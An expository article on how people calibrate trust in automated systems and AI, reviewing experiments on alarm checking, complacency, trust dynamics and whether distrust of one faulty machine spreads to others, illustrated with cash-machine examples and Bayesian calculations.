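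One way to apply Bayes' rule is to treat a person's starting belief as a set of imagined trials. A customer who expects one error in 100 payouts, and believes it as firmly as if she had seen 100 of them, should estimate 1 in 360 after 260 correct payouts, or five years of weekly use. The rule of three requires 20 years because it gives a cautious upper bound instead of a best estimate. If customers learn about cash machines as slowly as the participants learned about the AI system, many will keep counting longer than their own experience justifies.

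### Checking twice

A second check is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checks catches 90% of errors. If they fail independently, both miss the same error 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so the second check catches another 9% of all errors. If they always fail for the same reason, both miss the same 10% and the second check adds nothing.

Most pairs of checks fall in between. If 5% of errors are invisible to both checks and their other failures are independent, about 5.3% of errors get past both. The second check then catches 4.7% of all errors, roughly half of what a fully independent check would catch for the same effort.

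Counting the notes twice guards against a lapse of attention, but a customer may count two new notes that are stuck together as one both times. Comparing the receipt with the bank statement is an even weaker check on the notes, because both usually come from the machine's own record of what it paid out. Looking at the value of each note is a better second check because it can reveal a loading error that a count would miss.

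### Do people check at the right rate?

The most useful experiments on this question concern alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, asked 256 students to run a simulated chemical plant. An automatic system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a red light for those it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. The students decided whether to send each container for rework, while also doing sums to order chemicals. They gained two points for a correct decision about a container, lost two for a wrong one and gained 1.5 for each correct order. Part of their pay depended on the points.

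In every group, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm for 40% of sound ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, which changed how often an alarm was right. With about five faulty containers in 100, the system raised roughly four true alarms and 38 false ones, so 10% of its alarms were right. In the other groups, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were right. The students learned about the system in a practice session and then saw its exact figures.

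| Experiment | Students | Chance to check an alarm | What most students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Acted on nearly all alarms when 70% or more were right; many ignored nearly all when half or fewer were |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, taking about 8 seconds | Checked most alarms unless 90% were right |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, taking about 14 seconds | Much the same, with slightly fewer checks |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, with a third task to do | Acted directly when 70% or more were right, and often ignored alarms when 10% were |

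In the first experiment, the best policy was to act on every alarm if more than half were right and on none if fewer than half were. Many students followed it, but among the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 acted on some alarms and ignored others. People who can't tell true alarms from false ones make fewer correct decisions this way. If 30% of alarms are right, someone who acts on a random 30% of them decides correctly 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores them all.

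The points system in the second experiment gives a rough estimate of when checking was worthwhile. Checking turned a possible loss of two points into a gain of two, so it was worth four points multiplied by the chance that the student's best guess was wrong. But it took time away from ordering chemicals. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms had placed about 75 orders in 13 minutes when they could not check, so eight seconds were worth about 1.1 points. Checking was clearly worthwhile when half the alarms were right (a gain of 2 points), close to break-even at 30% and 70% (1.2 points), and not worthwhile at 10% and 90% (0.4 points).

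The students' behaviour fitted this estimate when 90% of alarms were right, as they usually acted without checking. It did not fit when only 10% were right, because they still checked most alarms even though nine checks in ten confirmed that the alarm was false. This group's decisions about alarms were correct 98% of the time, compared with 82% in the group whose alarms were right 70% of the time. But the three groups with the least reliable alarms placed only about 61 orders, about 14 fewer than similar groups in the first experiment.

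By the same estimate, students lost about two points by making a 14-second check, so at best the check made up for that loss. The students in the third experiment made only slightly fewer checks than those in the second. Giving students another task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect. People may notice that they are busy more readily than that each check loses them more points.

Even the busy students checked more when 30% of alarms were right than when 70% were, although the chance of a wrong guess was the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people find it worse to ignore a true alarm than to act on a false one. The penalties for the two mistakes were equal, but the students were playing chemical plant operators, who in real life would have reason to fear a missed fault more than a false alarm.

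A normal cash payout is more like a green light than an alarm, because it signals that nothing is wrong. In the second experiment, students did not check green lights that were right 98% of the time. When green lights were right 93% of the time, students checked about 40% of them, although each check could gain only 0.28 points on average. This is some evidence that people check more than the stakes justify once they know a machine makes occasional errors. But a 7% error rate is thousands of times higher than the official rate for cash machines, and the experiment did not test how people treat very rare errors.

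People under time pressure also have less time to spare for checking. In the experiment in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high. These differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each level, so the experiment could not show whether time pressure made people accept more of its mistakes.

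People can save effort by checking only the cases where an error is most likely. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when an AI system gave a confident prediction. This is sensible if the system is usually right when it is confident. The best policy they found left the confident cases to the AI and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction.

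### Can anyone be called complacent?

If the best rate of checking is sometimes zero, a missed error does not show that someone was careless. A customer who follows the rule and never counts will eventually lose a $20 note to a machine error, but the time saved over a lifetime of withdrawals will be worth more than the note.

Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar argument about professional operators in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. People watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so they will miss some faults even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. On their argument, operators are complacent only if they check an instrument less often than the best possible rate, and nobody can be called complacent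 until someone has worked out that rate.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than the others, which could suggest complacency, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have had the opposite effect, so in this case the calculation supported Moray and Inagaki's caution.

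One reply is that an investigator can sometimes tell that someone checked too little without knowing the exact best rate. Suppose a ship's officer can check the ship's position against a second, independent instrument in one minute, at a cost of $1, and running aground would cost at least $1 million. If d is one half, the check is worth its cost unless the chance of a dangerous error is below 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, it would take 1.5 million flawless checks to establish from experience that the chance is that low. An officer who never makes the check is therefore checking too little on almost any reasonable assumptions.

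Moray and Inagaki could answer that $1 is too low, because an officer who is comparing positions is not looking out of the window or at the radar, and the cost of the check includes anything the officer misses in that minute. This matters most on a busy bridge, where there are several dangers to watch for. On a quiet night in open water, a minute spent on the second instrument is unlikely to cost anything close to the value of what it protects.

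## What makes people trust a machine more or less?

In the doctoral dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that people running a simulated pasteurisation plant more often monitored the automatic controllers they distrusted than the others. Anything that changes trust can therefore change how much people check, regardless of how much checking would be best.

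*Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 127 studies from 101 papers, covering January 2002 to June 2013. In each study, people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and researchers measured how trust, or behaviour related to it, varied with another factor. The review sorts the influences on trust into three layers.

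Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the stakes and how confident the person feels at the time. Learned trust comes from what the person already knows about this machine or similar ones, and from what they learn while using it. A customer who dislikes gadgets, needs €500 urgently and once lost a card to the same cash machine has a reason of each kind to be uneasy.

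Most of this research used machines that few people ever encounter. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) reproduces Hoff and Bashir's counts. Of the 127 studies, 31 used aids for identifying combat targets and 11 used systems that look for weapons in luggage. Only eight examined age. *The Architecture of AI-Trust* (2026), a review of 57 studies of AI, similarly divides the influences on trust into user-based, context-based and dynamic factors.

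### The machine, the person or the setting

A meta-analysis combines many studies to estimate how strong an effect is. Studies that compare groups, such as users of a reliable robot and users of an unreliable one, usually report d, the difference in average trust measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Studies of how closely trust varies with another quantity report a correlation, r, for which 0.1 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.4 large.

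*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined studies of trust in robots. Kristin Schaefer, who worked on that analysis, extended it with other colleagues to all kinds of automation in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016). Their group comparisons use g, which is d corrected for small samples.

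| Meta-analysis | Measure | All factors | Machine | Person | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, 11 studies | d | 0.71 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Hancock and colleagues, 10 studies | r | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Schaefer and colleagues, 30 studies | g | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 | Too few studies |
| Schaefer and colleagues, 16 studies | r | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.16 | Too few studies |

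The machine has the largest effect in every row. Hancock and colleagues also separated a robot's performance, such as how often it fails, from attributes such as its personality and resemblance to a person. Performance correlated with trust at 0.34 and attributes at only 0.03. The gap was narrower in experiments, at 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes, but the performance figure came from just two studies.

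The evidence on how much the person affects trust is weaker than it looks in the table. Hancock and colleagues' figure of −0.02 comes from two studies, one of which found almost no effect and the other a large negative one. In Schaefer and colleagues' group comparisons, the person mattered nearly as much as the machine. The machine's performance is probably the strongest influence on trust, but these results do not show that the person hardly matters.

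The averages also depend on how much researchers varied each factor. An experiment that compares a robot that often fails with one that never fails is likely to find a large effect of performance. Nearly all cash machines pay correctly, so differences in their reliability can explain little of why some customers trust them and others don't. Differences between people and settings may explain more.

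Later meta-analyses examine trust in AI. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues analyzed 65 articles and found that characteristics of the person, the AI system and the setting all predicted trust. Some of these characteristics were unrelated to how well the system worked. Explaining a system's output seems to increase trust only a little. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

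Consumers are also slightly averse to AI on average (d = −0.21), according to *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants. The aversion depends strongly on context, and the analysis attributes part of it to how researchers study the question. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that expectations of performance affected acceptance through trust and attitudes. This fits the sequence from belief to attitude to intention that Lee and See borrowed from psychology.

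### Differences between people

Some people expect more of a machine before they have seen it work. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants rated their general trust in automation from 1 to 5. Later, at the start of each task, they guessed how likely the AI system was to be right. Their guesses were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point of general trust. People who knew more about AI also started with higher expectations.

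Pak and colleagues compared students, cadets at the US Military Academy and adults aged about 70. The 146 participants read 16 short stories about people using technology and rated from 1 to 7 whether the person in the story should trust it. The technology was reliable in half of the stories, including one about a cash machine.

Students rated their trust in reliable machines at 5.6 on average and in unreliable ones at 3.5. Cadets gave reliable machines 4.5 and unreliable ones 4.8, and older adults gave them 5.0 and 4.9, so neither group's trust depended noticeably on reliability. Cadets' trust depended more on what the machine did: they gave 5.8 to machines that supplied information and 3.5 to machines that made decisions or acted on them. The other groups did not make this distinction overall.

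Pak and colleagues suggest that military training encourages cadets to treat automation as a teammate, and that experience with combat systems may make them wary of machines that make decisions, but they tested neither explanation. Their participants were also judging stories, and people might respond differently to a machine that had just failed them.

Trust also varied with the kind of technology. Older adults rated their trust in transport technology at 6.3, but banking technology at only 4.0 and health technology at 3.8. Students also trusted banking and health technology less than transport and consumer electronics, while cadets' trust did not differ significantly between fields. A failure in a car can kill, so high stakes cannot fully explain the lower trust in banking and health. Each field had only four stories, so the particular machines in them may have affected the result. *Demographic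 influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* reports that earlier work found more trust in AI for low-stakes or computational tasks and less in healthcare, criminal justice and autonomous transport.

Older adults in Pak and colleagues' study trusted the machines slightly more than students did on average (5.0 against 4.6). But *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* describes earlier research in which older adults often started with less trust in AI and responded more to feedback. In Pak and colleagues' study, the gap between older adults' trust in transport and banking machines was several times larger than the average gap between the age groups, so age alone is a poor predictor of how much someone will trust a particular machine.

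There is less evidence on national culture. People may turn to machines when they distrust each other. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) reports results that support this idea, with AI making up for people and institutions that are seen as untrustworthy. By the same reasoning, a customer who suspects bank clerks of stealing might prefer a cash machine.

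People who generally trust machines more may also be better at noticing when automation fails. In 1993 Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire with 16 statements about common types of automation, including cash machines. A higher score indicates a greater potential for complacency. When researchers compared high and low scorers on a monitoring task, the high scorers detected 53.4% of automation failures and the low scorers 18.7%.

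This result is the opposite of what we would expect if trusting people were gullible, although one such comparison does not prove that they are more vigilant. It suggests that the questionnaire is a poor way to identify people who will miss failures. Pak and colleagues' results also count against the questionnaire. Their three groups had almost identical average scores on the scale (between 50.6 and 51.6), but only the students trusted unreliable machines less. A general tendency to trust automation seems to shape what people expect at first, but there is much less reason to think that it determines how well they watch the machine afterwards.

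### How trust changes with experience

Lee and Neville Moray studied learned trust in 1992, also with a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the set-up. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each one automatically or by hand. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale, and Lee and Moray used the ratings to build a model in which trust depends on earlier trust, the plant's performance and faults. In simplified form:

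T(t) = a × T(t − 1) + b × P(t) − c × F(t)

Here T(t) is trust after trial t, P is performance on that trial, and F is 1 if there was a fault and 0 otherwise. The weights a, b and c come from the ratings. The version in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also includes performance on the previous trial.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 0.6, b = 3.2 and c = 3, and that the plant performs perfectly (P = 1) even when there is a fault. Without faults, trust settles at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 = 8. A single fault lowers it to 5. If no more faults follow, trust rises to 6.2, 6.9 and 7.4 over the next three trials, then keeps approaching 8. This matches Lee's finding that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials.

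Because the equation is linear, it can predict trust values outside the scale. It also does not account for how trust stabilises as people keep using the same machine. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) compares the equation with a model based on Bayes' rule, which predicted participants' trust more accurately.

Failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports from several experiments. Some newer models allow for this difference. For example, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) switches between linear equations so good and bad performance can have effects of different sizes.

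It can be sensible to hold one failure against a very reliable machine, even after it has worked many times. Suppose a customer thinks that a cash machine makes an error either once in 10,000 payouts or once in 100. An error is 100 times more likely from the worse machine, so one error multiplies the odds that this is the worse machine by 100. A correct payout lowers those odds by only about 1%, so it would take roughly 460 correct payouts to cancel out the error.

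The same reasoning justifies a smaller difference when errors are common. If someone knows only that the machine is right either 90% or 70% of the time, it takes between four and five successes to cancel out one failure. So an experimenter who finds that people give failures more weight than successes still has to work out how much more weight failures should get.

### Trust and self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators tended to take manual control when their confidence in doing the job themselves exceeded their trust in the automation. In Lee's dissertation, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers.

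Two operators can trust a controller equally and still use it differently. If a fault has just lowered both operators' trust from 8 to 5 out of 10, the one who rates her own ability at 4 leaves the controller on automatic, while the one who rates his at 6 takes over. An observer might wrongly conclude that he trusts the controller less.

The two operators' later experience will also differ. The first sees the controller work correctly on the next trial, and her trust rises to 6.2. The second may not see how it would have performed. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, distinguish automation that people can observe without relying on it from automation that they can judge only by using it. Air traffic controllers can watch a radar work without accepting its information, but nobody can tell how well a photocopier sorts pages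 without letting it sort some.

In Gao and Lee's model, people who get no new information about a machine gradually return to their original belief about it. An operator who began with a high opinion of the controller may eventually try it again, while one who began as a sceptic may go on working by hand indefinitely. As with the photocopier, someone who always goes to a teller gets no first-hand evidence of whether the cash machine pays correctly.

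Biswas and colleagues found that people similarly weigh their trust in AI against their confidence in themselves. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the system answer. When their estimate of the system's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points, the odds that they would let it answer increased by nearly half. An equal rise in self-confidence reduced those odds by about a quarter.

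### Why equally costly errors do unequal damage

Two errors with the same consequences for the user can reduce trust by very different amounts, but Lee and Moray's model, in the simplified form above, subtracts the same amount of trust for every fault.

An error usually lowers trust more when the user has little experience of the machine. Suppose a customer starts out trusting a cash machine as if she had already seen it make ten payouts, nine of them correct. If the first real payout is wrong, her estimate of the machine's reliability falls from 90% to 82%. If the first 99 payouts are correct and the hundredth is wrong, it falls only from 99.1% to 98.2%. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate after all hundred payouts is the same whether the error comes first or last, but a customer who stops using the machine after an early error won't see the correct payouts that would have raised her estimate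 again.

Researchers can miss the damage from early errors if they measure trust only at the end. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (2013), Munjal Desai and colleagues had people report changes in their trust while operating a robot. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but questionnaires after the run did not show the loss. This is a problem for much of the evidence in the table above, because Hancock and colleagues found that studies of robots almost always measured trust once, after the interaction.

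Mistakes on tasks that look easy are especially damaging to trust. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson gave people an imperfect aid for detecting targets. When the aid made mistakes on easy targets, participants trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they most needed help. They performed worse overall than people whose aid made mistakes only on difficult targets.

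The participants seem to have assumed that anything that can handle a hard case can also handle an easy one. That is often true of people, but a task that is easy for a person can be hard for a machine. Many cash machines count notes accurately but cannot tell a £20 note from a £10 note, so a customer who receives the wrong notes may mistakenly conclude that the machine cannot count either.

The type of error also matters. Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" to mean acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance", in a narrower sense than usual, to mean carrying on as normal when no alarm sounds. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed faults to reduce reliance on silence.

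In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley asked 32 students to do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that missed faults seemed to affect only the students' reliance on its silence, as expected. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both that reliance and their compliance with its alarms, and it harmed overall performance more.

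A likely reason is that people notice a false alarm because it interrupts them, but learn of a missed fault only if they find it some other way. False alarms are not always worse, however. Madhavan and colleagues also compared the two types of error and found that both had similar effects when the aid made mistakes on easy targets.

People can also overlook a machine's successes or credit them to other people. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake, either because the adviser had asked it to check or because it was monitoring the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

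The adviser's mistakes reduced trust in the adviser, but seeing the AI assistant correct them did not increase trust in the assistant. Participants may have treated the session as a test of the adviser. The session was also short, and a single correction is weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. Someone who watched it catch mistakes for a year might trust it more.

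## Does distrust of one machine spread to others?

Anna and Ben are waiting at a cash machine. Anna distrusts machines and expects them to fail at the worst moment. Ben has nothing against machines, but this one gave his neighbour €20 too little yesterday. If they both withdraw €200 and count the notes, a bystander will see no difference between them.

Anna has general distrust, meaning she distrusts machines as a class, or a whole system, regardless of how well the part she is using has performed. She will count her cash at the next machine too, or queue for a teller instead. Ben has specific distrust, meaning he distrusts one machine, component or function because of something he knows about it. He will probably walk to the machine across the road and put the notes in his wallet without counting them.

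Ben and Anna would also need different evidence to change their minds. Ben would stop worrying if he heard that an engineer had replaced the dispenser, or that his neighbour had found the missing note in a coat pocket. Neither would do much to reassure Anna, who never thought the problem was this particular dispenser. She would need evidence about machines in general, such as figures showing that they make fewer mistakes than tellers, or years of using different ones without a problem.

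Anna's attitude resembles low dispositional trust, where dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. But people might also come to distrust machines in general after a single failure. If Ben starts counting his notes at the machine across the road, his distrust has begun to spread.

### Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray looked for this kind of spread in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes the set-up. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant that was partly automatic, and after each session they answered questions about how much they trusted it. They could leave a pump on automatic or control it by hand.

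Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even one that did not affect the plant's performance. When operators came to distrust one function of a component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but the distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. The two functions were probably the pump's control and its display, which Lee's participants rated separately in a repeat of the experiment.

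A customer who sees the wrong balance on a cash machine's screen might start to doubt that the machine counts notes correctly, but still trust the ticket machine at the station.

Operators used automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Whether distrust spreads therefore affects how operators divide their attention. An operator who distrusts only the faulty pump can give it most of her attention, but if her distrust spreads to the whole plant, she has to divide her attention among all its parts.

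John Lee and Moray's experiments of 1992 and 1994 gave a similar result. One of three subsystems in a pasteurisation plant occasionally failed, but operators' trust in the other two did not fall, according to Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*.

FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one attempt to replicate Muir and Moray's work and records it as failed. The results differ mainly on how trust develops. Muir and Moray found that faith came before a sense of predictability, but in Jieun Lee's experiments, dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee's results neither contradict nor confirm the finding that distrust stayed within one component.

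### Distrust of a whole system

Later experiments by Stephen Rice and colleagues gave a different result. The researchers distinguish two kinds of trust. With component-specific trust, people judge each automated aid on its own record. With system-wide trust, they judge the aids together, and one bad aid lowers their trust in the good ones.

*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises the early studies. In 2010 David Keller and Rice had people fly a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and participants could accept or ignore its advice. An unreliable aid reduced their trust in a reliable one. Keller and Rice used a similar task with 36 participants in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*.

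With only two gauges, one bad aid makes up half the system, so it might be reasonable to take it as typical. Rice and another colleague, Geels, therefore used four gauges, three of them with perfect aids, and removed the flying task. The bad aid still reduced trust in the others. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Participants performed better overall when they had information and feedback about the aids, but judging by how often they agreed with each one, they still largely trusted the aids as a single system.

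Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were perfect. False alarms and missed faults both made participants depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms had the larger effect. False alarms affected both how readily participants acted on the other aids' alarms and how much they relied on those aids when they gave no alarm. Geels-Blair, Rice and another colleague reported the same pattern that year.

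In other studies, people only imagined a failure. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, by Winter, Rice and Reid, describes an online survey in which some participants imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and others imagined a flight without the failure. They then rated their trust in the mask system, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screen. Those who imagined the failure trusted all five less. In most cases, their trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as their trust in the masks.

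Rice and colleagues repeated the flight scenario with 94 Americans. They gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Those participants rated the light, cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. In both studies, people who imagined a failure gave lower ratings overall. But the main comparison averages the failed device with the four others, and the size of the drop differed between devices, so a large drop for the failed device could account for much of the overall difference.

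Distrust can also spread from machines to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, gave the mask scenario to 392 people in the United States and India. Participants lost trust in the other devices and in the pilots, flight attendants, maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. The maintenance manager may well have been partly responsible for the faulty masks, but the flight attendants probably were not.

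Emotion may explain part of this. Mehta and Rice found that participants' feelings partly accounted for the effect. In Rice and colleagues' two studies, people who said they felt more negative when automation fails also lost more trust in the working devices. These feelings accounted for 21% of the variation in this loss of trust in the flight study and 18% in the car study. But participants reported their feelings after reading about the failure, so they may have felt bad because they already believed that one fault was a sign of others.

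### When one failure is evidence about another

Passengers who distrust a plane's flaps after its oxygen masks fail may be rational, because the same airline maintains both. Distrust should spread from one part to another only if both could fail for the same reason.

Suppose the same company made parts A and B of a machine. The user thinks there is a 10% chance that the maker is bad, in which case each part makes an error on 20% of uses. Otherwise the maker is good and the error rate is 1%. Before seeing either part work, the user should expect part B to have an error rate of

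0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.9%

Part A then makes an error on its first use. The chance of having a bad maker and an error was 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020, and the chance of having a good maker and an error was 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The probability that the maker is bad is now

0.020 ÷ (0.020 + 0.009) ≈ 69%

and the expected error rate of part B is

0.69 × 20% + 0.31 × 1% ≈ 14%

The user should expect nearly five times as many errors from part B as before, even though B has made no errors. If the two parts fail for independent reasons, as they would if different companies made them and the user's opinion of one company didn't affect their opinion of the other, the estimate for B should stay at 2.9%.

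The table adds two cases in between. In one, the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the parts share a maker. In the other, the parts certainly share a maker, but the user has already seen part B work correctly 20 times in a row.

| What the user knows | Expected error rate of B before A's error | After A's error |
|---|---|---|
| The parts share a maker | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| There is a 30% chance that they share a maker | 2.9% | 6.3% |
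| The causes of error are independent | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| The parts share a maker, and B has worked 20 times in a row | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A good record protects trust in part B because a bad maker's part would work 20 times in a row only about 1% of the time. Part A's error is still evidence against the maker, but the user now has stronger evidence in the maker's favour.

Whether Ben should distrust other machines depends on why this one paid his neighbour too little. If a contractor put €10 notes in the €20 cassette, Ben should be wary of every machine the contractor filled that morning, including those of other banks. If a torn note jammed the dispenser, he has little reason to count his cash from the machine across the road.

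### Why the experiments disagree

The calculation suggests one reason for the different results. The operators in the pasteurisation plant could see how each component performed, so their situation was closer to the last row of the table. People who imagined a flight knew nothing about the flaps except that they were on the same plane as the faulty masks, which put them closer to the first row.

Lopez and colleagues also note that only three studies of this kind ran over several days, and these are among the few to find that people trust each component separately. They suggest that distrust may become more specific as people get to know a system, but nobody had tested this directly. Expertise could have a similar effect, but Rice and colleagues did not include any pilots, who would know which of an aircraft's systems depend on each other.

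Experience explains the gauge experiments less well, because someone who knows that an aid is always right has no reason to doubt it when another one fails. Geels and colleagues gave participants information and feedback, and distrust still spread. Lopez and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave participants feedback on every component. Participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but one bad component still lowered their trust in the good ones.

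Perhaps participants found it too much work to keep a separate record for each aid. Someone who watches eight gauges could instead remember how often the aids are right on average. If seven are perfect and one is right 70% of the time, the average is about 96%, so this person would trust the seven good aids slightly too little and the bad one far too much. If people do this, the loss of trust in each good aid should shrink as the number of good aids grows, which researchers could test.

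A heavy workload might make such shortcuts more tempting. Lopez and colleagues note that in many of the studies where distrust spread, people had a time limit, a difficult main task or a second task. But Rice and Geels found the same effect when participants had nothing else to do.

Making the parts look different does not seem to be enough to stop distrust from spreading between them. In an experiment by Kluck and others, which Lopez and colleagues also describe, participants worked with four drones that either looked alike or differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups, perhaps because people still thought of each one as another drone. Plant operators may have found it easier to judge a pump and a heater separately because they do different jobs.

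The findings may also conflict partly because researchers count any loss of trust in a reliable component as system-wide trust, even if people lose much more trust in the faulty one. The plant experiments may have been too small to detect a slight spread of distrust. Jieun Lee's first replication had only 12 participants.

Lopez and colleagues tried to make the parts of a system seem more distinct by giving them different voices. They asked 82 students to adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand in an app or by leaving them to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all four rooms, while the rest had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 trials, but over the next 48 the automatic control in the living room failed 40% of the time. The table shows average trust on a scale from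 0 to 100.

| Assistants | Room | Trust before the failures | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice | Other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | Living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices | Other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

The small drop in the last row was not statistically significant. Lopez and colleagues conclude that four voices encouraged component-specific trust, because trust changed only for the living room. They interpret the one-voice result as system-wide trust, because trust in the other rooms also changed when failures occurred in one room. But trust in those other rooms went up. Distrust did not spread in either group, so we can't tell from this experiment whether separate voices prevent it from spreading.

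The reliable rooms may have looked better next to the faulty one. A second possible explanation is that the students had now seen those rooms work in 48 more trials, and their first ratings were low for a system that had made no errors. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge this but favour their own explanation. The number of voices also had no significant effect on how often students used the automation. Both groups could easily do the task by hand and lost nothing by making mistakes, so the results may not apply to a busy cockpit.

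### From one algorithm to another

The parts of a plane or a house belong to one system, but people may also connect algorithms from different organisations. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) examined this in 13 studies, mostly about government services, with 3,724 participants.

In one study, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or a person working for the state of Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. In a similar study of people who worked or had trained in technology, the averages were almost the same.

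Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than people are. When 502 participants rated how similar the members of each group were to one another, the average was 5.6 for algorithms and 4.5 for people. This difference accounted statistically for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. Participants who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed much the same gap.

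In another study, some participants were told that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. This reduced the rating for the second algorithm from 5.3 to 4.6, close to the 4.5 that participants gave a person. A general dislike of algorithms would not explain the drop, because participants were still judging an algorithm. However, saying that the algorithms had little in common came close to saying that the first failure was irrelevant.

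Every participant in these comparisons read about a failure, so the results show that people expect more errors from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the first failure raised that expectation.

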